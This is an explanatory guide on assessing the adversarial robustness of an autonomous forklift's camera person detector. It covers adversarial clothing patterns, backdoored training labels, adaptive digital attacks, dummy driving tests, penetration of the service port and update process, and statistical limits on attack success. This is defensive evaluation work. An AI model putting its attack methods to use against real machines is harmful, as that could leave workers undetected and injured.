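**Missed-person time** is the longest continuous period in which a person is in the truck's path and within its monitored range but the safety logic receives no report of them.

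**Stopping distance under attack** runs from the point where the truck should have detected the person to the point where it stands still:

d = v(tₘ + t_b) + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, tₘ the missed-person time at the start of the approach, t_b the delay before the brake acts and a the deceleration. With the values assumed earlier (2 metres per second, 0.2 seconds and 2 metres per second squared), d is 1.4 metres plus 2 metres for every second of missed-person time. If the truck monitors the 3 metres ahead, it can miss a person for up to 0.8 seconds, or eight frames, and still stop within that distance. At 0.5 metres per second, the limit is about 5.7 seconds.

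Testers have to count **needless stops** per hour of ordinary operation, with every defence switched on, and report them next to the attack success rate, because a truck that never moves has an attack success rate of zero. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), a study that bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated images, notes that a detection method that is 60% accurate can be very useful if it never raises a false alarm, or worthless if it flags many ordinary pictures. The manufacturer should therefore plot needless stops against attack success for several settings of each defence, instead of reporting only the setting that looks best.

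### Reviewing data and suppliers

The second step starts with a list of everything that outsiders contributed to the detector, including pretrained weights, labels and training software. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Security of AI-Systems* lists heavy reliance on external sources among the design choices that promote attacks. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends a similar procedure in its cybersecurity guide. A company identifies its system's assets and the people who deal with them, links the two, looks for vulnerabilities, adds controls and reviews the controls regularly. For the forklift, this might reveal that one employee of the labelling company can delete labels without a second person checking.

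Testers can also look for backdoors directly by photographing people in many kinds of workwear and comparing the miss rates. If the detector misses people wearing one jacket in 90% of pictures and people in other workwear in 1%, someone should check the training labels for pictures of that jacket. But ten garments, ten carried objects and ten ways of carrying them make 1,000 combinations, and the attacker may have chosen a trigger outside them. The review can show where tampering was possible but can't rule it out, because backdoored weights look like any others.

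### Attacking the model digitally

In the third step, the testers receive the detector, its weights and all its defences, and attack them on a computer. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), in which Tramèr and colleagues broke the thirteen defences mentioned earlier, describes a good method. For each defence, the researchers looked for reasons it might fail, wrote a loss function that an optimiser could exploit, ran the attack, and repeated the process using what they learned.

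For the forklift, the attack has to account for every check between the camera and the brake. If the truck slows whenever a detected person suddenly disappears, a pattern that hides someone in most frames may fail, and the testers need to look for one that hides the person from the start of the approach.

Digital tests can cover thousands of poses, distances and lighting conditions. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness under the simulated conditions, but failed attacks prove much less, because the testers have tried only some of the possible attacks. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender would have to show that no attack works.

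### How evaluations go wrong

The most common mistake is to test with a weak attack. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, was meant to illustrate how networks behave, and some defences stop it almost perfectly but fail against stronger attacks. Testers can also stop an attack too early. On common image collections, white-box attacks often need 100 to 1,000 steps, so Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to check that the attack's success rate doesn't rise. It is also a mistake to test only with the attack used in adversarial training, since the model may have adapted to that attack alone.

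Attacks that ignore the defence are harder to spot, because the results look like good news. Several comparisons can expose them:

- An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step.
- A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box attack.
- Random noise shouldn't find errors that the optimised attack misses.
- A larger permitted change should never lower the success rate.

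If a result breaks one of these rules, the attack is probably faulty and the model may be no stronger than before. The four-pixel classifier used earlier illustrates the last rule. Its score for a person was 0.4, and an attack with limit ε lowers it by 6ε, so the person is still detected at ε = 0.05 but not at ε = 0.1. With no limit, every attack should succeed, because the attacker can replace the whole image with one of an empty aisle. A reported resistance of 95% with no limit therefore means that the attack used in the test doesn't work.

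Average success rates can also mislead. Suppose one attack fools the detector on 40 of 100 pictures and another fools it on 40 others. Each attack has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who can choose between them succeeds on 80 pictures. Carlini and colleagues therefore want testers to record, for each picture, whether any attack worked.

Another common mistake is to treat digital results as physical ones. Much research assumes, often without stating it, that the attacker can edit pixels directly. Carlini and colleagues defend tests with small pixel changes by arguing that a model that fails them will "almost certainly" fail under more realistic conditions too. For the forklift, failing such a test is a reasonable warning but doesn't prove that a physical attack would work, because nobody can print a change of 1/255 in every pixel, and printed patches often lose much of their digital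 effect. It is even less safe to infer physical resistance from digital resistance, since a detector that resists small pixel changes may still miss someone in patterned clothing.

The guide deals mostly with classifiers, and some of its numbers are old because it dates from February 2019. It also warns that its checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, so an assessor who merely ticked off the items would be misusing it.

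### Driving at dummies

In the fourth step, the truck drives toward soft dummies in a closed hall with nobody in its path, while an operator holds a separate emergency stop. The testers print the patterns that worked best in the digital step and put them on the dummies, on the wall behind them and on nearby objects. They vary the distance, angle, light, load and pose. Tests with lasers or strong light need a laboratory that can protect people's eyes.

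A dummy has to look like a person to the detector for the test results to be valid. If the detector finds real people in 99% of ordinary frames but the dummy in only 80%, every attack will seem stronger than it is. Testers can compare the dummy with volunteers standing in front of a truck whose drive is disconnected.

The tests also need control runs with plain clothing and with random patterns. Suppose the truck touches the dummy in 12 of 100 runs with a random pattern and in 20 of 100 with the optimised one. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, so the optimisation may have had no effect. The 12 contacts with a random pattern would then be the more urgent problem.

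These tests include the real lens, brake and floor, which no simulation captures completely. They can't cover many conditions, because each run takes minutes.

Suppose the truck never touches the dummy in 300 independent runs. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%, which matches the rule of three. At four minutes a run, the tests take 20 hours.

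This bound holds only if the runs are independent. If the testers used 30 patterns ten times each, and each pattern either always works or never does, they have only 30 independent results and the bound rises to 9.5%.

The bound also applies only to the mix of attacks that the testers sampled. Suppose one in 200 of the patterns they might have drawn works every time, and the others never work. Three hundred random draws would miss all the working patterns with a probability of 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. An attacker who finds one working pattern can reuse it with a success rate of 100% rather than 1%. Carlini and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion cases. Testers should therefore use the strongest patterns they have instead of a random selection.

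### Breaking into the software

Penetration testing means trying to break into a system with the owner's permission. For the forklift, testers would try to get in through the service port, the site network and the update process, first as a visitor with no password and then as an employee with one. They would try to install an old signed release, raise the confidence threshold, shorten the monitored zone and replace the camera's video, all on a truck that can't drive off.

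The assessor should ask whether any route leads to a change that could injure someone, and whether the truck refuses the change or at least records it. A success rate is the wrong measure, since a default password works every time. A single successful route is enough to fail the truck until somebody closes it. Finding none shows only that these testers found none in the time they had. Booz Allen's laboratory tests indicated that AI models can now do part of this work quickly, which should make it cheaper to repeat.

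### Checking the safe state

In the sixth step, the testers cover the lens, cut the camera cable, delay the frames and alter a file while the truck is moving. They measure how long the truck takes to stop, and check whether it holds a raised load and whether it restarts without a person's confirmation. They should repeat these tests on a ramp, where stopping is harder.

The simplest and most informative test is to replace the detector's output with a permanent report of an empty aisle and drive the truck at a dummy. Because the test simulates a successful attack, it doesn't matter whether the attacker would have used a jacket, a backdoor or a changed threshold. NIST describes a similar approach for generative AI, in which developers can design a system on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output.

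A forklift with a separate scanner should stop. The basic forklift in this example has only the camera, so it will hit the dummy every time, and no amount of adversarial training would change that. The test doesn't show how likely such an attack is, or what happens if somebody defeats the scanner as well.

### Retesting after changes

New weights, a different camera, a changed threshold and a newly published attack are reasons to test a person detector again. These tests have the same two limits that NIST describes for evaluations in its chapter on generative AI. They measure vulnerabilities at one moment, and they may underestimate what an attacker with more time or luck could do.

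The manufacturer should test each new version with attacks created for it, as well as with the old attacks, which an attacker may still have. A pattern optimised for last year's weights will probably work less well on this year's, just because the weights are different. If only the old attacks are repeated, the new version may look more secure even though a pattern optimised for it would work as well as the old pattern did on the old version.

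The digital attacks can run automatically after every change. A change to the brake requires new driving tests, but these can reuse the existing attack patterns. Retesting keeps the evidence valid for the truck that the customer receives, but it does not cover attacks that appear later.

For each step, the assessor should receive enough to repeat the work or find a mistake in it:

| Step | Evidence for the assessor |
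|---|---|
| Attacker and harm | Threat models, the definition of a successful attack, and excluded attacks with the person responsible for each |
| Data and suppliers | Origin and version of all data, weights and software, who could change them, and results of label checks |
| Digital attacks | The tested weights, the attack code and settings, success rates for several limits, and failed attempts |
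| Driving tests | Video and logs of every run, including controls, and the detection rate for dummies and volunteers |
| Penetration test | The testers' time and starting access, every route they tried, and proof that repairs work |
| Safe state | Stopping time and distance for each fault, the state of the load, and the result of the empty-aisle test |
| Retesting | All changes since the last test, with a reason for each test that nobody repeated |

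### Can attacks give an upper bound on the failure rate?

Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023), in *Safety-critical computer vision*, tried to connect adversarial tests directly to the limits of functional safety. They trained image classifiers of a common design, ResNet, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They also trained a simpler network on handwritten digits. They then tested many combinations of attacks and defences, using 100 pictures and ten steps per attack. No defence helped against every attack, and one attack could change the answer for 80% of the pictures with only small alterations. They concluded that every ResNet configuration they tested fell far short of safety-critical standards.

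Their argument for a bound runs roughly as follows:

1. Dust, lens flare or a failing sensor can accidentally alter a picture in the same way as an attacker.
2. An attack finds the worst alteration.
3. Therefore, the failure rate under attack is an upper bound on the failure rate in real use.

The second premise is false for the attacks that Meyers and colleagues used. They acknowledge that none of these attacks is provably optimal and that the attacks therefore underestimate the failure rate at best. A stronger attack would find more errors, so the measured rate is a lower bound on the worst case. The first premise doesn't support their conclusion either, because accidental changes to an image can exceed the limit set for the attacker. A box in front of a worker's chest changes thousands of pixels by far more than these attacks were allowed to.

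Another problem is that the study measures failures per second of computing time. If a computer processes 100 attacked pictures in one second and gets 50 wrong, the rate is 50 failures per second. On a computer twice as fast, the rate is 100, though the network makes the same mistakes. The study accepts this consequence, but a safety integrity level limits dangerous failures per hour of a machine's operation, a limit that does not depend on processor speed. The study also treats an accuracy of 99.96% as about 10⁻⁴ failures per second, when it means four errors in 10,000 pictures.

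Its interpretation of the standards is also stricter than that of machine builders. It calls SIL 1 and SIL 2 generally unacceptable for safety-critical systems, although certified sensors for machines have these levels. It leaves out separate attack detectors on the assumption that each component must meet the limit alone. However, IEC 61508 assigns the level to a complete safety function, which may have a second channel.

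The study gives good evidence for a narrower conclusion, that these classifiers don't withstand small deliberate changes. One successful attack is enough to show this about a network, and it is stronger evidence if the attack was weak. The study doesn't show how often the classifiers would fail in ordinary use, and it didn't test person detectors.

Meyers and colleagues also suggest running such attacks after every software change, as a quick way to compare versions. This is a good idea as long as nobody treats a pass as proof of safety. A ten-step attack on 100 pictures can justify rejecting a new version of the forklift's detector, but not approving it.

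### What the published guidance offers

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, not to be confused with the British standards body) has worked on AI audits with the research institute Fraunhofer HHI and TÜV-Verband, the association of the country's technical inspection companies. The three organised a workshop in 2020, and Fraunhofer HHI (2021) presented the resulting white paper, which argues that AI needs its own audit and certification procedures because nobody can sufficiently trace how deep learning models reach their decisions.

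The second white paper, *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (BSI, TÜV-Verband and Fraunhofer HHI, 2022), introduced a Certification Readiness Matrix. The matrix plots the stages of a system's life cycle against technical aspects such as security, which helps compare how ready different uses of AI are for an audit. A high rating would mean that an assessor could examine the system, which might still be insecure.

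The office has also tried out an audit on a road-vehicle example, a traffic-sign classifier (von Twickel, 2023, *Towards Secure AI Systems*). The classifier's ordinary accuracy was above 99%, and it had to stay above 90% under difficult conditions. It failed both in heavy rain, where it classified 2,031 of 2,580 pictures correctly (78.72%), and under a projected gradient descent attack, where it classified only 552 correctly (21.40%).

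The classifier passed two other checks. The code kept the training and test pictures apart, and the classifier's decisions depended on the figures, colours and shapes of the signs, as they should. A model can evidently rely on the right features and still be easy to fool, so an assessor shouldn't accept an explanation of its decisions as evidence of security.

The trial is useful because it produced a pass-or-fail result against a fixed numerical limit. But the limit has no apparent connection to injuries, and the attack was digital. The project chose the traffic-sign classifier, which doesn't control the vehicle directly, mainly because it was feasible to test. Von Twickel said at the time that methods for auditing AI either didn't exist or weren't yet practical enough.

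TÜV AUSTRIA has since developed an audit catalogue with risk-dependent minimum requirements and statistical tests on independent samples. Such samples are suitable for assessing functional performance but don't represent an attacker.

AESIA's guide covers a wider range of threats, including supply-chain attacks and attempts to learn about a model from its power consumption or response times. It isn't binding, and it explains Article 15 of the AI Act, which no longer applies directly to machinery. Its two running examples are a system that grants aid and one that deals with attendance at work. The forklift's manufacturer could use the guide's list of threats and review procedure, but would have to work out for itself the consequences for a moving machine.

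NIST is the most helpful of these on how to attack a model. It recommends white-box attacks to test the worst case and says developers must evaluate defences against strong adaptive attacks. It is also the most candid about the limits. Widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind available in cryptography, so most defences are based on experience and may fail against new attacks. NIST doesn't define an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application.

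The best way to use this guidance for the forklift is to take the attack methods from NIST, the supplier review from AESIA and the idea of a written verdict from the German trial, but the driving tests have to come from machine safety.

### Who should do the testing?

The manufacturer's own engineers should test the system first, because they know it and can repair what they find, but they shouldn't make the final judgement. Carlini and colleagues warn that people who have spent months on a defence easily convince themselves that it works, and that when an attack fails, the reason is often a mistake in the attack. Tramèr and colleagues' success in breaking thirteen defences supports this warning.

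A second team should therefore repeat the digital attacks and the penetration test with full access and a fixed amount of time. Its pay must not depend on the truck passing. The team also needs the detector's working code. According to Carlini and colleagues, a team that examined several published defences in 2018 spent five times longer rebuilding them than evaluating their security. An assessor who receives only a description of the detector would likewise waste most of the allotted time rebuilding it. If the manufacturer is worried about trade secrets, the team can work on its premises.

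The team needs both machine-safety and security specialists. If a security laboratory finds a pattern that hides people in 80% of frames, it may not know whether the truck can still stop. A machine-safety laboratory can measure the stopping distance to the centimetre but may test only patterns from the internet. The assessor, whether a notified body or the manufacturer's own safety department, should approve the threat model before testing starts and attend some of the driving tests. Nobody who helped design the defences should act as assessor.

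### Setting a limit without an attack rate

PL d permits up to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, but nobody knows how often people will attack the forklift, so no test result converts directly into such a rate. The manufacturer can still turn the calculation round. Suppose it reserves a tenth of the permitted rate for attacks, and its tests support a success rate of at most 1%. Encounters under attack must then be rarer than

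10⁻⁷ / 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour

or one in about 11 years of continuous operation. If the warehouse wants to allow for one such encounter a year, the success rate has to be below 0.09%, which would take about 3,400 runs without a contact. This calculation is honest about what it assumes, but the warehouse still has to judge whether the assumption is plausible.

Testing against a fixed amount of attacker effort avoids the need to estimate the attack rate. The truck passes if, for example, two specialists with full access can't make it touch a dummy within four weeks. This resembles the IEC 62443 security levels, which describe the attacker that a system should withstand. The result depends heavily on who the specialists are. Attackers will also achieve more in four weeks each year as AI tools improve, so the limit would need regular revision.

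A minimum accuracy under attack, such as the 90% in the German trial, is easy to measure but hard to justify, because the remaining 10% could be errors in scattered frames, which do little harm, or one person in ten whom the truck never detects.

The most defensible limit for the forklift is that it must still stop before touching a standing dummy when the detector is forced to report an empty aisle. Setting this limit doesn't require estimating how often anyone attacks the camera or how skilled they are, and a truck with a separate scanner can meet it. The manufacturer still needs a different limit for attacks on the scanner and the shared software. A reasonable choice would be no contact in 300 runs with the strongest attacks available, and no way for an intruder to change a safety setting.

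The manufacturer and the assessor should set all these limits before the first test, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose numbers the truck already meets. They should also limit needless stops, perhaps to one per shift, so that the warehouse staff aren't tempted to switch the protection off.
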